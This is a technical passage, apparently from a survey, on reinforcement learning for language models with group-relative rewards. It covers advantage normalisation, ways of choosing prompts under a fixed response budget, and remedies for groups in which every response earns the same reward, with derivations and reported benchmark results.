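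In the first pair of runs, the model trained with the division produced 121 invalid outputs in 3,188 forecasts, compared with 3 for the model trained without it, which explains part of the difference between them. In the second pair, the counts were 10 with the division and 13 without, so invalid outputs don't explain that difference. Ye and colleagues found no significant difference in how often the model's top choice was correct.

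This distortion arises because the outcome is random and the whole group shares it. The distortion does not arise for a mathematics problem with a fixed correct answer.

### One divisor for the whole batch, or none

Batch-wide normalisation avoids most of these distortions, because a single prompt has little effect on the divisor. The table shows the typical size (root mean square) of the advantages in three groups, assuming a batch standard deviation of 0.5.

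| Group of eight | Group divisor | Batch divisor | No divisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four correct | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| One correct | 1 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| Half the rewards 0.50, half 0.51 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.005 |

Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch keeps the groups in the same proportion to each other as plain rewards do. It changes only the overall step size from batch to batch, so with AdamW it should behave much like no division. In the 1.5-billion-parameter runs by Ge and colleagues, it finished 1.0 to 1.6 points above REINFORCE, and in the 7-billion-parameter runs on mostly solved prompts it finished slightly below. Neither forecasting study tested it.

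Removing the division can also do harm when training sums several rewards. *GDPO* (2026) describes a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that learned to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for the required format. Ordinary GRPO raised the share of correctly formatted outputs from 5% to 76%. Without the division, the share fell to 0%, averaged over five runs, while accuracy hardly changed. Normalising each reward separately before combining them raised the share to 81% and gave the highest accuracy.

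## Which prompts should a fixed budget of responses be spent on?

Generating responses takes up much of the time in this kind of training, so developers want to generate them for prompts the policy can learn from. With 0/1 rewards, the common rule is to prefer prompts that the policy solves about half the time. At a 50% pass rate, reward variance is highest and zero-variance groups are rarest. If prompts are otherwise alike, the gradient estimate also has its best signal-to-noise ratio at that pass rate.

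Reward variance falls slowly on either side of its maximum at a 50% pass rate. It is still 84% of the maximum at pass rates of 30% and 70%, and 64% at 20% and 80%. Variance is therefore a strong reason to avoid prompts with pass rates near 0% and 100%, but only a weak reason to prefer a pass rate of 50% to one of 30%.

Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, offer another argument for the rule. They measure how much a policy can learn from a prompt by the KL divergence between the initial policy and the best policy under a KL penalty with coefficient $\beta$. They state that this divergence is at least $p(1-p)/(2\beta^2)$, which is highest at 50%. That expression is a good approximation for large $\beta$, but it is not a lower bound, because at a pass rate of 50% the true divergence is always smaller. The exact divergence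 peaks at

$$p = \beta - \frac{1}{e^{1/\beta}-1},$$

which is 42% for $\beta = 1$ and 10% for $\beta = 0.1$. With a weak penalty, the argument favours hard prompts.

### Filtering after sampling

*Dynamic sampling*, from *DAPO*, drops every group whose answers are all correct or all incorrect, and samples new prompts until the batch is full. This leaves the expected direction of the batch update unchanged, although it appears to favour prompts of medium difficulty.

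Let $U_x$ be the average update from a group for prompt $x$, and $q_x$ the probability that the group is mixed. Zero-variance groups contribute nothing, so the average update from a mixed group is $U_x/q_x$. In the refilled batch, prompt $x$ appears in proportion to $q_x$. The two factors cancel, and the average over all prompts is

$$\frac{1}{Q}\,\mathbb{E}_x[U_x],$$

where $Q$ is the overall share of mixed groups. Hard prompts appear less often in the batch, but their updates are larger when they do. The result needs a reward and a loss that give zero-variance groups no gradient, so a KL penalty, an entropy bonus or a length penalty would break it.

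Because of the cancellation, dynamic sampling does not bias the expected update towards a narrow band of medium difficulty, although *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that it biases training this way. Hard prompts still have a practical disadvantage because they contribute through rare, noisy groups.

Gan, Li and colleagues (2026) raise a similar objection in *Learning from Hard Prompts*. They prove that, on a hard prompt, filtering increases the average penalty for an incorrect response much more than the average advantage of a correct one. This is the mixed-group bias that Yang, Chen and colleagues describe, and it does not change the direction of the update here either. With groups of eight and a pass rate of 10%, filtering multiplies the total contributions of correct and incorrect responses by the same factor, 1.76.

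Filling a batch with $N$ mixed groups takes about $N/Q$ groups. If 60% of groups have zero variance, the batch requires 2.5 times as many responses, and at 85% it requires 6.7 times as many. *Confucius3-Math* (2025), a paper on a model for Chinese school mathematics, reports generating up to three to nine times as many samples per batch. Some of these samples came from mixed groups that no longer fit into the batch, and the developers tried saving them for the next one.

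Plain GRPO with $N/Q$ prompts per step would, on average, produce as many mixed groups as dynamic sampling from the same number of responses. Dynamic sampling is therefore close to using a larger batch, with the advantage that the number of mixed groups stays constant as the policy improves. It makes each update less noisy but does not extract more information from each response.

The best-known result comes from *DAPO*, where adding dynamic sampling to the paper's other changes raised the AIME 2024 score from 42% to 50%, using Qwen2.5-32B and 16 responses per prompt. *DAPO* also reports that dynamic sampling reached the same performance sooner, and argues that the extra sampling need not add much time when every step has to wait for its longest responses. But the comparison does not include a run with an equally large sampling budget and no filtering.

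Dynamic sampling did less well in *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), where it added over 25% to the time per step and hindered further improvement after about step 75. The paper attributes the second effect to filtering, which it says can remove all the correct responses to a prompt and leave the incorrect ones. DAPO keeps or drops all the responses to a prompt together, so this cannot be the cause if the implementation followed DAPO.

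### Stricter filters

Bae and colleagues also drop mixed groups if their share of correct responses lies outside chosen limits. They trained two Qwen2.5 models on mathematics problems with 16 responses per prompt, and averaged the scores on five benchmarks:

| Share correct in the groups kept | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Any (plain GRPO) | 26.3% | 39.6% |
| Above 0 and below 1 | 27.3% | 39.9% |
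| 0.1 to 0.9 | 28.4% | – |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | 29.8% | – |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 30.1% | 41.8% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 29.9% | – |

The steady rise for the 3B model is partly luck. The model trained with the 0.1–0.9 filter solved 13.3% of the AIME problems and the one trained with plain GRPO solved 3.3%, a difference of three problems if the test has 30. Without AIME, the gain from the 0.1–0.9 filter shrinks to 0.1 points, while the gain from the 0.3–0.7 filter is still almost 4 points.

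Filters that excluded only easy or only hard prompts scored between 23.8% and 25.9%, below plain GRPO. One of them dropped only groups in which every answer was wrong, which should have little effect. Its score of 24.9% suggests that either results vary considerably between runs or the filter discarded signal from the additional rewards for format and language, which can still vary within those groups.

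The 0.4–0.6 filter exceeded plain GRPO's best validation reward in less than half as many updates, but it discarded so many groups that training could take longer overall. The time needed to generate responses therefore limits how strict a filter can usefully be.

Unlike dynamic sampling, these filters discard groups that carry a signal, so they change how much each prompt counts. With 16 responses, dynamic sampling keeps a prompt with a 10% pass rate 81% of the time, while the 0.3–0.7 filter keeps it 1.7% of the time.

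### Predicting variance before sampling

A selector that predicts which prompts will produce mixed groups avoids generating responses to the others and then discarding them. In *Goldilocks RL*, Mahrooghi and colleagues train a second language model, with 0.6 billion parameters, to predict a question's reward standard deviation from its text. For each place in the batch, this selector scores eight random questions. The policy trains on the one with the highest score 80% of the time and on a random one otherwise. The selector then trains on the observed standard deviations.

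Because the method predicts from the text, it works on questions that the policy has never attempted. This matters for OpenMathReasoning, a dataset of over 3 million problems on which Mahrooghi and colleagues trained five models. They compared Goldilocks with plain GRPO and with Prompt Curriculum Learning (PCL), which picks questions with a predicted pass rate near 50%. The last column shows how much Goldilocks reduced the number of updates needed to match GRPO's final accuracy.

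| Model | GRPO | PCL | Goldilocks | Updates saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 16.0% | 14.5% | 20.0% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.0% | 37.5% | 44.6% | 28% |
| Qwen3-4B | 54.0% | 53.9% | 56.7% | 42% |
| Phi-4-mini (4B) | 40.1% | 38.4% | 44.3% | 49% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.3% | 50.6% | 52.6% | 49% |

All methods used eight GPUs, but Goldilocks and PCL used one of them to run the selector and so generated one eighth fewer responses per update. This brought the saving in responses for the 7B model to about 56%. The 1.5B result held across four seeds, at 44.5% for Goldilocks (standard deviation 0.3 points) and 40.3% for GRPO (0.6 points).

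PCL did worse than GRPO for four of the five models, even though it follows the 50% rule directly. One reason may be that a predicted pass rate of 50%, like an average reward of 0.5, can come from a mix of very easy and very hard questions that the selector cannot tell apart. Questions that all have a 30% pass rate would be much more useful, but PCL would rank them lower. Goldilocks avoids this mistake because it predicts the spread of rewards itself.

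When the same prompts come up often, a record of past results can replace the selector. MoPPS keeps a probability distribution over each prompt's pass rate and updates it after every group. On Polaris, a dataset of about 50,000 questions, MoPPS reached 38.9% with the 7B model, compared with 36.0% for Goldilocks and 33.6% for GRPO. Goldilocks scored higher than MoPPS with the four smaller models.

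*LEEPS* (Liang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) selects some prompts using past results and others using predictions. If a prompt's latest group was mixed, LEEPS samples it in proportion to $\hat p(1-\hat p)$, where $\hat p$ is the share of correct responses in that group. If a prompt is new or its latest group had zero variance, LEEPS estimates its pass rate from similar prompts, using the language model's internal representations to measure similarity. The method adjusts the balance between the two kinds of prompt so that about 90% of groups are mixed. Selection adds only about two seconds per step.

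### When predictions go stale

A pass-rate estimate becomes outdated as the policy improves. Bae and colleagues filtered their data once before training, keeping problems that their initial 3B model solved 20% to 80% of the time. The final score was 26.3%, the same as without filtering. When they used a larger model to estimate difficulty instead, the score was 28.4%.

Methods that keep updating their estimates may still never correct an estimate that is too low, because the policy may not see that prompt again. An estimate that is too high wastes only a few responses, since the next group reveals the error. Goldilocks counters both errors by training its selector only on the latest 128 questions and choosing some questions at random. In the 1.5B runs, though, leaving out the random choices barely affected accuracy.

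*LEEPS* keeps prompts with a zero-variance group as candidates but lowers their priority each time they are chosen. When Liang and colleagues removed the separate treatment of known and uncertain prompts, the share of all-correct groups rose from 6.3% in the first 50 steps to 21.9% in the last 50.

*Prompt Replay* (Baroian and Berger, 2026) reuses prompts soon after measuring their pass rates. It stores prompts with pass rates between 25% and 75% and fills up to three quarters of each batch from this store, starting with those closest to 50%. The current policy generates new responses each time a prompt is reused. A prompt must wait ten steps before reuse and can be reused at most 15 times.

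In experiments with Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B, the method raised accuracy faster than the baseline at first, but accuracy then levelled off. In two of the three experiments, the baseline eventually levelled off about 2 points higher. Baroian and Berger suspect they reused prompts too aggressively. The method also saved no time in one of the Qwen3 runs, where generating responses was not the bottleneck.

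They also warn about Qwen2.5-Math, a popular model family for such studies. Training the 1.5B model on the same 32 prompts at every step worked at least as well as using all 13,000. If the choice of prompts matters so little for this model, gains on it are weak evidence for a selection method. All the main results in *LEEPS* come from Qwen2.5-Math models.

### Moving the budget during sampling

A third approach is to sample a few responses per prompt before allocating the rest. VIGOR, from *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (Jiang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman, 2026), starts with two responses per prompt. The half of the prompts with the highest observed reward variance get four more, the top half of those get eight more, and the top half of those get another 16. Half of the prompts thus end up with 2 responses, a quarter with 6, an eighth with 14 and an eighth with 30. The average is eight, the same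 as in the GRPO baseline.

When Qwen2.5-3B was trained on MATH, VIGOR reached a target accuracy with 2.3 times fewer responses than GRPO. In programming runs with Qwen3-8B and three seeds, VIGOR reached GRPO's final score with 1.49 times fewer responses and raised the share of fully solved problems from 44.0% to 45.7%. The policy improved more slowly when Jiang and colleagues instead gave the extra responses to prompts chosen by difficulty or at random.

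The theory behind VIGOR predicts that its advantage grows with the number of rounds if reward variances follow a Pareto distribution, which has no upper limit. But the variance of a 0/1 reward cannot exceed 0.25, so with such rewards the advantage must eventually stop growing.

A standard result on sampling suggests a more even allocation. An estimate of an average over prompts is least noisy when each prompt gets responses in proportion to the standard deviation of a single response's contribution. If log-probability gradients have similar lengths, that standard deviation is proportional to the standard deviation of the reward. A prompt with a pass rate of 10% should then get 60% as many responses as one at 50%, and a prompt at 1% only 20% as many. VIGOR gives some prompts 15 times as many responses as others. VIGOR's first decision is also very noisy, since two responses to a prompt with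 a 50% pass rate agree half the time.

*Reinforce-Ada* instead gives harder prompts more responses, so that at least one is more likely to succeed. This takes more responses per useful group, but it keeps hard prompts in training.

PODS, from *Not All Rollouts are Useful*, saves computation in the update instead. It generates a large group of responses and trains only on a subset with widely varying rewards. If 4 of 32 responses are correct, the most varied subset of eight contains all four correct responses and four incorrect ones. The reward variance rises from 0.11 in the full group to 0.25 in the subset, but the number of correct responses stays the same. In a comparison by Jiang and colleagues with groups of 32, PODS needed 5.3 times as many responses and 4.0 times as much time as VIGOR to reach the same accuracy. A method that reduces computation in the update is at a disadvantage when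 generation takes most of the computation.

### Gains per update and per generated response

A method that needs few updates can still use many responses, so its efficiency depends on which of the two is counted. Two studies report enough detail to make both comparisons. Liang and colleagues trained on 17,000 mathematics problems from DAPO, and Jiang and colleagues trained on MATH mixed with DAPO problems. Both used eight responses per prompt and averaged scores over six benchmarks. GRESO, the method from *Act Only When It Pays*, uses results from earlier in training to decide which prompts to sample.

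| Comparison | GRPO | Method | Responses, relative to GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic sampling, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.0% | 38.0% | 2.2 times |
| Dynamic sampling, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 45.2% | 45.6% | 2.1 times |
| LEEPS, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.0% | 39.2% | same |
| LEEPS, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 45.2% | 47.5% | same |
| GRESO, Qwen2.5-7B, equal updates | 49.8% | 50.3% | about twice |
| GRESO, Qwen2.5-7B, equal responses | 49.8% | 49.0% | same |
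| VIGOR, Qwen2.5-7B | 49.8% | 51.0% | same |

Dynamic sampling lengthened training by 53% for the smaller model and 36% for the larger one, and both models' scores stayed below those from plain GRPO at equal numbers of responses. GRESO's advantage also disappeared at equal numbers of responses. However, these runs lasted only two epochs, which puts GRESO at a disadvantage because it needs one epoch to collect its statistics.

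LEEPS and VIGOR still outperformed their baselines when compared at the same number of responses. But the gains were small, at 1 to 2 points, and both studies used the best checkpoint for each method.

### Is a pass rate of one half really best?

The rule treats prompts with the same pass rate as equally useful, but their gradients can differ because the gradient is the reward variance times the gradient gap. A prompt with a pass rate of 10% has as large a gradient as one at 50% if its gap is 2.8 times as long. With GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation, the gap only has to be 1.7 times as long.

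Selection also changes the objective. If prompts come up in proportion to some function of their pass rate, that function multiplies the weight on $\nabla p$. With $\sigma = \sqrt{p(1-p)}$, the weights are:

| Prompts sampled | REINFORCE | GRPO, large groups |
|---|---|---|
| Equally often | $1$ | $1/\sigma$ |
| In proportion to $\sigma$ | $\sigma$ | $1$ |
| In proportion to $\sigma^2$ | $\sigma^2$ | $\sigma$ |

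Sampling in proportion to $\sigma$ exactly cancels GRPO's extra emphasis on very easy and very hard prompts, which is how IS-GRPO recovers the average pass rate as its objective. A stronger preference for prompts with intermediate pass rates reverses that emphasis. In the bottom right case, raising a pass rate from 1% to 2% counts about a quarter as much as raising one from 50% to 51%. Baroian and Berger warn that the policy can forget how to solve easy prompts that no longer appear, and that hard prompts may never become learnable, so they fill at least a quarter of each batch with fresh prompts.

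Gan and colleagues provide evidence for giving hard prompts more weight. Their method, DA3PO, adds one rule to DAPO, which doubles the advantages of correct responses when fewer than half of the responses in a group are correct. In large groups, for a prompt with a pass rate $p$ below 50%, this multiplies the expected update by $2-p$ without changing its direction. The multiplier is 1.9 at a pass rate of 10%. They trained Qwen3 base models with 4 and 8 billion parameters for 200 steps with 16 responses per prompt. Averaged over seven mathematics benchmarks, DA3PO beat GRPO, DAPO and GSPO by about 5 points at both sizes. It also improved the chance of solving a problem at least once in several attempts.

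The method also enlarges the overall update, so isolating the effect of difficulty would require a comparison with a higher learning rate. Still, the result is compatible with VIGOR's advantage over choosing prompts by difficulty. DA3PO gives more weight to rare successes that sampling has already found, whereas choosing hard prompts produces many failed responses. It may help to give hard prompts more weight in the update without sampling more responses to them.

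### Choosing prompts by the direction of their gradient

*GradAlign* replaces the pass rate with a direct estimate of whether training on a problem would help with the intended task. Yang, Du and colleagues compute the average policy gradient $G_v$ on a small set of trusted validation problems and score each training problem $x$ by

$$\cos(g_x, G_v) = \frac{g_x \cdot G_v}{\|g_x\|\,\|G_v\|},$$

where $g_x$ is the problem's own gradient. To first order, a small step along $g_x$ improves validation performance if this score is positive. The method trains on the highest-scoring problems and regularly recomputes all the gradients, because they change with the policy.

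Yang, Du and colleagues exposed a weakness of the 50% rule by replacing the rewards for half of the training problems with coin flips, which gives those problems an apparent pass rate of 50% and a gradient gap of zero. In a second experiment, only 12% of the problems came from the target task, a number puzzle called Countdown. A third experiment used a large collection of web problems and tested the models on several subjects. The table gives the average test accuracy. LearnAlign selects problems whose gradients agree with those of other training problems.

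| Selection | Half of rewards random | Countdown | Web problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 37.2% | 10.4% | 45.0% |
| Pass rate closest to 50% | 15.2% | 15.2% | 44.3% |
| LearnAlign | 39.1% | 28.2% | 45.0% |
| GradAlign | 44.4% | 34.0% | 47.1% |

In the first experiment, over 80% of the problems chosen by the 50% rule had random rewards, compared with 18% to 30% of GradAlign's choices. Few datasets are as noisy as the one in that experiment. The web problems are more typical, and on them the rule did no better than random selection. For most of those tests, however, Yang, Du and colleagues had already removed problems with pass rates outside 20% to 80%. Reward variance differs little within that range, so preferring pass rates near 50% was unlikely to add much.

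GradAlign generated 16 responses for each of 5,120 candidate prompts, then trained on 1,280 of them with 128 responses each. Yang, Du and colleagues put the extra computation at about 65%, although the settings they list imply 52%. They did not give random selection the same total budget, but random selection's accuracy on the web problems began to fall after step 120, so longer training would probably not have brought it level with GradAlign.

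The method depends on validation problems that resemble the target task, though it may not need many. On Countdown, ten validation problems were enough to reach a test accuracy of 32.7%. Training directly on a validation set of competition problems improved the score on those problems but not on the test sets.

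## What can be done when every response earns the same reward?

Prompt selection reduces the number of responses needed by avoiding zero-variance groups, but it also leaves out problems that the policy always fails, which may be the ones its developers most want it to solve. To learn from these problems, the policy needs a way to reach a correct response, or at least a reward that distinguishes near misses from nonsense. If a policy always succeeds on a prompt, further training on that prompt has little room to raise the pass rate and is useful only for another aim, such as shorter or more varied solutions.

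A remedy can produce a gradient without adding information about which responses are better. Giving unequal advantages to eight equally wrong responses may do this. Demonstrations, hints and checked intermediate answers do add such information.

### Supervised finetuning before reinforcement learning

A demonstration can provide a strong gradient even if the policy would almost never produce it. In the one-logit example, supervised finetuning raises the pass rate from 0.01% to 10% in 7.1 units of time, and reinforcement learning then takes 13.3 units to reach 50%. Reinforcement learning alone takes 10,017 units to go from 0.01% to 50%.

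In 2023, Razin and colleagues compared this warm-up with three simpler changes to PPO. The table gives the average rewards on NarrativeQA over three runs.

| Change | Training reward | Test reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.101 | 0.116 |
| Learning rate 10 / 100 / 1,000 times higher | 0.012 / 0.053 / 0.039 | 0.020 / 0.048 / 0.012 |
| Temperature of 1.5 / 2 / 2.5 instead of 1 | 0.077 / 0.060 / 0.044 | 0.118 / 0.104 / 0.088 |
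| Entropy bonus of 0.01 / 0.1 / 1 | 0.080 / 0.024 / 0.011 | 0.113 / 0.019 / 0.013 |
| Supervised finetuning first | 0.537 | 0.544 |

The warm-up also worked when it was much shorter. With 1% of the labelled inputs and 40% of the optimisation steps, later PPO training reached 96% of the reward it reached after a full warm-up. Some of that reward comes from the supervised phase. But the gain during the PPO phase was also roughly 5 to 18 times as large as without a warm-up, and far fewer inputs had a reward standard deviation near zero.

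A few demonstrations can teach a model to answer the question instead of continuing the input text, which may be why so few were enough. A policy that already answers questions but can't solve a hard problem may need many more demonstrations.

Newer methods add supervised updates to reinforcement learning only on prompts that the policy keeps failing. *Distill Where You Fail* (2026) starts from on-policy distillation, in which a stronger teacher model evaluates each token of the policy's own responses. On prompts that the policy always failed, this feedback was strongly negative and did not guide the policy towards a correct solution. The method therefore adds a supervised loss on correct solutions the teacher wrote in advance, which is equivalent to giving every token of those solutions an advantage of 1.

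Imitating a teacher can improve a model on the kind of task it trains on but make it worse on others. Lee, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization*, tested two imitation methods, ReLIFT and RSTG, on Qwen3.5 models with 0.8 and 2 billion parameters. The models trained on questions about images, with a 27-billion-parameter teacher. Compared with GRPO, both methods raised average accuracy on image benchmarks by 1.2 to 2.1 points but lowered it on text and video benchmarks by 0.3 to 1.4 points. Both keep imitating the teacher throughout training, so imitating it only during a brief warm-up might do less damage.

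A supervised warm-up can also go on too long. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* links excessive supervised finetuning to entropy collapse during later reinforcement learning, and this collapse makes zero-variance groups more common.

### Hints and partial solutions

A hint in the prompt can make success common enough for the policy to learn from its own responses. If the hint raises the pass rate from 0.1% to 30%, the share of groups of eight responses with zero reward variance falls from 99.2% to 5.8%. The new variance is informative because the verifier still checks every answer. However, the policy is now learning to solve the prompt with the hint rather than the original prompt.

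For partial solutions, the difference is easy to write down. Let $s$ be the opening steps of a response and $V(x,s)$ the pass rate when the policy continues from them. Then

$$\nabla V(x) = \sum_s \pi(s|x)\, \nabla V(x,s) + \sum_s V(x,s)\, \nabla \pi(s|x).$$

Training from a supplied opening follows $\nabla V(x,s)$ for that opening alone. The policy learns to finish the solution but not to begin it that way, because this training omits the second sum. If the policy would almost never write that opening itself, the first sum also gives it almost no weight. Any improvement on the original prompt then depends on what finishing from the opening and solving from the prompt alone have in common.

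Lee and colleagues designed a prompt that makes copying harder. When the policy answers a question correctly less than half the time, it gets the question again with two candidate solutions, a correct one by the teacher and a wrong one of its own. The candidates are in random order, and the prompt doesn't reveal which is correct. The policy then writes eight new responses, which earn the usual 0/1 reward. The next table shows how the 2-billion-parameter model did with different additions to the prompt. All runs in the table also revisit questions that the policy mostly failed. An AI judge, GPT-6 Astra, decided whether a response was copied.

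| Added to the prompt | Accuracy with the addition, start → end of training | Copied | Text | Image | Video |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | – | 47.4 | 59.2 | 61.9 |
| A hint | – | – | 47.6 | 60.4 | 61.6 |
| The opening of a solution | – | – | 46.3 | 59.5 | 61.0 |
| Correct solution only | 88% → 95% | 87% | 46.3 | 57.6 | 60.2 |
| Correct and wrong solution, with their authors | 67% → 89% | 79% | 46.5 | 57.9 | 60.3 |
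| Final answers of both solutions | 45% → 48% | 0% | 47.1 | 58.9 | 62.0 |
| Correct and wrong solution, unlabelled | 23% → 56% | 14% | 49.1 | 60.8 | 62.6 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that the policy benefits from having to compare the two solutions. In the row with only the final answers, the average pass rate stayed near 50%, where reward variance can be highest, yet the model did no better overall than with nothing added. A policy can guess between two answers without learning how to solve the problem.

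The full method, ZPPO, adds a second kind of prompt that lists the policy's own wrong answers and reasoning. This brought the three averages to 50.4, 62.0 and 63.2. Among questions that the policy had failed in all eight attempts and that came up again, it later solved 28% at least half the time without help, compared with 4% under GRPO with the same revisiting. The special prompts without revisiting did no better than revisiting alone.

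GRPO with twice as many responses took longer than ZPPO and still scored lower, so extra computation does not explain ZPPO's gain. But Lee and colleagues ran the competing methods in their own training set-up, which may not have suited all of them, and their confidence intervals reflect differences between benchmarks rather than between training runs. ZPPO also has no correct solution to show when the teacher fails a question too, which became more common as the policies got larger.

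*ExTra* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) takes the opening from the policy's own failed responses, so it doesn't need a teacher. The pass rate on a prompt is an average over all the openings the policy might write, so unless they all have the same pass rate, some have a higher one than the average. If the pass rate on a prompt is 0.1%, a group of six responses has a 0.6% chance of containing a success. Continuing all six from an opening with a 5% pass rate raises that chance to 26%.

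Such an opening is hard to find. ExTra picks the opening that the policy wrote with the lowest average entropy, on the assumption that sound reasoning involves less uncertainty. In a test on 600 openings from hard problems, entropy had a correlation of −0.23 with later success, which was stronger than the correlations for 20 alternative measures but still weak. Used alone with a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, restarting raised average accuracy by 0.9 points but lowered pass@16 (the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts) by 1.2 points.

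### Rewards for partial progress

*SCOPE-RL* breaks a hard problem into sub-questions with answers that a program can check. If fewer than half of the eight responses to the original problem are correct, the policy gets a second prompt with the sub-questions followed by the problem. It sees the questions but not their answers. When there are $m$ sub-questions and the policy answers the first $k$ correctly before its first mistake, the reward is

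$$R = \frac{k}{2m} + \frac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[\text{every answer is correct, including the final one}].$$

With four sub-questions, a response that gets two right and then makes a mistake earns 0.25, and one that fails only the final question earns 0.5. So a group of responses can have reward variance even if no final answer is correct. The difference in reward is informative because the reference answers to the sub-questions come from outside the policy.

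Partial credit can leave a policy stuck producing responses that are only partly right. The risk is smaller here because each sub-question is meant to be a step towards the final answer. However, a response that reaches the correct final answer by another method but misses the third of four sub-questions earns only 0.25.

The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 2,400 problems from each of two datasets. With the first dataset, the sub-questions raised average accuracy on four mathematics and science benchmarks from 55.8% under GRPO to 65.9%, and with the second, from 53.6% to 62.4%. Part of the gain may come from the sub-questions in the prompt, which guide the policy towards a solution, rather than from the partial credit. The method also has to sample a second group of responses for each hard problem.

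*SEVA* (Yuan, Nian and colleagues, 2026) uses a process reward that is less closely tied to the goal. It trains a 3-billion-parameter model to decide whether a source document supports a claim. The model must output matching passages, a chain of reasoning, a verdict, a confidence level and a diagnosis of any error. The format counts for 10% of the reward, the passages and the reasoning for 30% each, and the verdict and the diagnosis for 15% each, with a small adjustment for confidence.

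With this reward, the F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy) on the ClearFacts benchmark rose from 64.9 to 69.0, and the share of outputs in a valid format rose from 72% to 100%. With a 0/1 reward for the verdict, F1 stayed below 65 and the format did not improve.

However, the scores for the passages and the reasoning depend mostly on whether the required fields contain enough text and an allowed label. They do not depend on whether a quoted passage appears in the source or whether the reasoning makes sense. According to Yuan and colleagues, a response with good reasoning and a wrong verdict earns about 0.63, while one with poor reasoning and a correct verdict earns about 0.28. Much of the added variance therefore reflects how completely the model filled in the required fields. The trained model also rejected too many claims, and its F1 on another benchmark, HaluEval, fell from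 42.0 to 39.4. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the diagnosis score, which gives the model more ways to earn reward when it rejects a claim.

They blame vanishing reward variance for the failure of the 0/1 reward, but their numbers don't fit this explanation well. They put the initial pass rate at about 37%, so if all claims were equally difficult, only 2.5% of groups of eight responses would have zero variance. Either the model was nearly always right on some claims and nearly always wrong on others, or something else held back training.

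### Can rewarding or penalising a whole group help?

The simplest way to get a gradient from a zero-variance group is to give every correct response an advantage of 1 and every wrong one −1. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* describes a related method that adds virtual rewards to such groups. For example, adding a reward of 1 to eight failures would give each failure an advantage of −0.35. The paper reports that its method reduces advantage collapse by 58% to 63% and improves accuracy. The reduction in collapse is weak evidence of learning, because replacing zero advantages with any other numbers reduces measured collapse.

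The exact effect of advantages of ±1 follows from the gradient gap. On average, the zero-variance groups add

$$p(1-p)\left[\,p^{G-1} + (1-p)^{G-1}\right](g^+ - g^-)$$

to the update. This points in the right direction, but it is small compared with the noise. At a pass rate of 1% and with groups of eight, it makes GRPO's average update about 36% larger and multiplies the squared noise by 13. Training would need about seven times as many responses to estimate the gradient as reliably. A smaller penalty adds less noise, but even the best choice, about 0.03, improves the signal-to-noise ratio by only 1%. (These figures assume that gradient size does not depend on correctness and that the signal is small.)

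Eight failures are unsurprising at a pass rate of 1%, so they provide very little information. Making those eight responses less likely mostly moves probability to other wrong responses. At a pass rate of zero, the average update is exactly zero.

Le, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *No Prompt Left Behind*, vary the advantage from token to token. Their method, RL-ZVP, uses the entropy $H_t$ of the policy's choice at position $t$:

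$$A_t = \begin{cases} \alpha H_t & \text{if all responses are correct,} \\ -\alpha\left(\max_k H_k - H_t\right) & \text{if all responses are wrong.} \end{cases}$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$ and a maximum entropy of 3, a token at a position with entropy 2 gets an advantage of 0.2 in a correct response and −0.1 in a wrong one. At entropy 0.05, the advantages are 0.005 and −0.295. This is meant to reinforce important decisions in correct responses and avoid discouraging exploration in wrong ones.

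However, entropy does not directly show whether a response is correct. $H_t$ depends on the tokens so far but not on the token the policy then chooses, so it is the same for a good choice and a bad one. Entropy can change how much a position counts, but only the verifier's result for the whole group provides information about correctness.

Le and colleagues nevertheless report large gains over GRPO with two Qwen3 base models. The table gives the average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

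| Method | 1.7B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 31.1% | 49.9% |
| Dynamic sampling, equal number of responses | 30.6% | 35.1% |
| Dynamic sampling, 3 to 5 times as many responses | 32.9% | 49.6% |
| RL-ZVP | 33.9% | 55.1% |

Further tests with the smaller model suggest the gain is fragile. On three of the benchmarks, GRPO averaged 46.8%. RL-ZVP averaged 49.9% with $\alpha = 0.1$ and 48.2% with 0.2, but only 46.8% with 0.05 and 45.8% with 0.3. With advantages of ±1 instead of entropy weights, RL-ZVP scored 46.9%, which agrees with the calculation above. In the 8B experiment, GRPO's accuracy dropped sharply during the first 200 gradient steps, so RL-ZVP's lead there may be partly due to an unstable baseline.

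In the experiments by Lee and colleagues, RL-ZVP improved on GRPO by only 0.1 to 0.3 points. LENS, which penalises wrong answers more when the policy is confident in them, gained 0.3 to 0.6 points. *Beyond Entropy* (2026) also argues that entropy does not distinguish correct from incorrect reasoning. Its method instead weights each token by a contrastive score meant to track correctness. With training only on zero-variance groups, this method scored 3.2 points higher than RL-ZVP on average across seven benchmarks.

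Developers who give zero-variance groups no advantage must still decide whether to include them when normalising over the whole batch. If 60% of groups have zero advantages, including those zeros makes the batch standard deviation 37% smaller and the remaining advantages 58% larger. Including them therefore enlarges the updates most when the fewest groups contribute to them. Lee and colleagues got the best results by leaving the zero-variance groups out of the calculation, while including them was worse than not normalising at all.

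### When every response is correct

If a policy already solves a problem every time, its responses can still differ in ways that matter. ExTra rewards variety. It represents each response as a vector that captures its meaning, and gives correct responses a bonus of

$$1 - \text{(highest cosine similarity to another response to the same prompt)}.$$

Wrong responses get no bonus, so the policy cannot earn it by failing in unusual ways. Hu and colleagues add the bonus after GRPO's normalisation because adding it before would distort the correctness reward.

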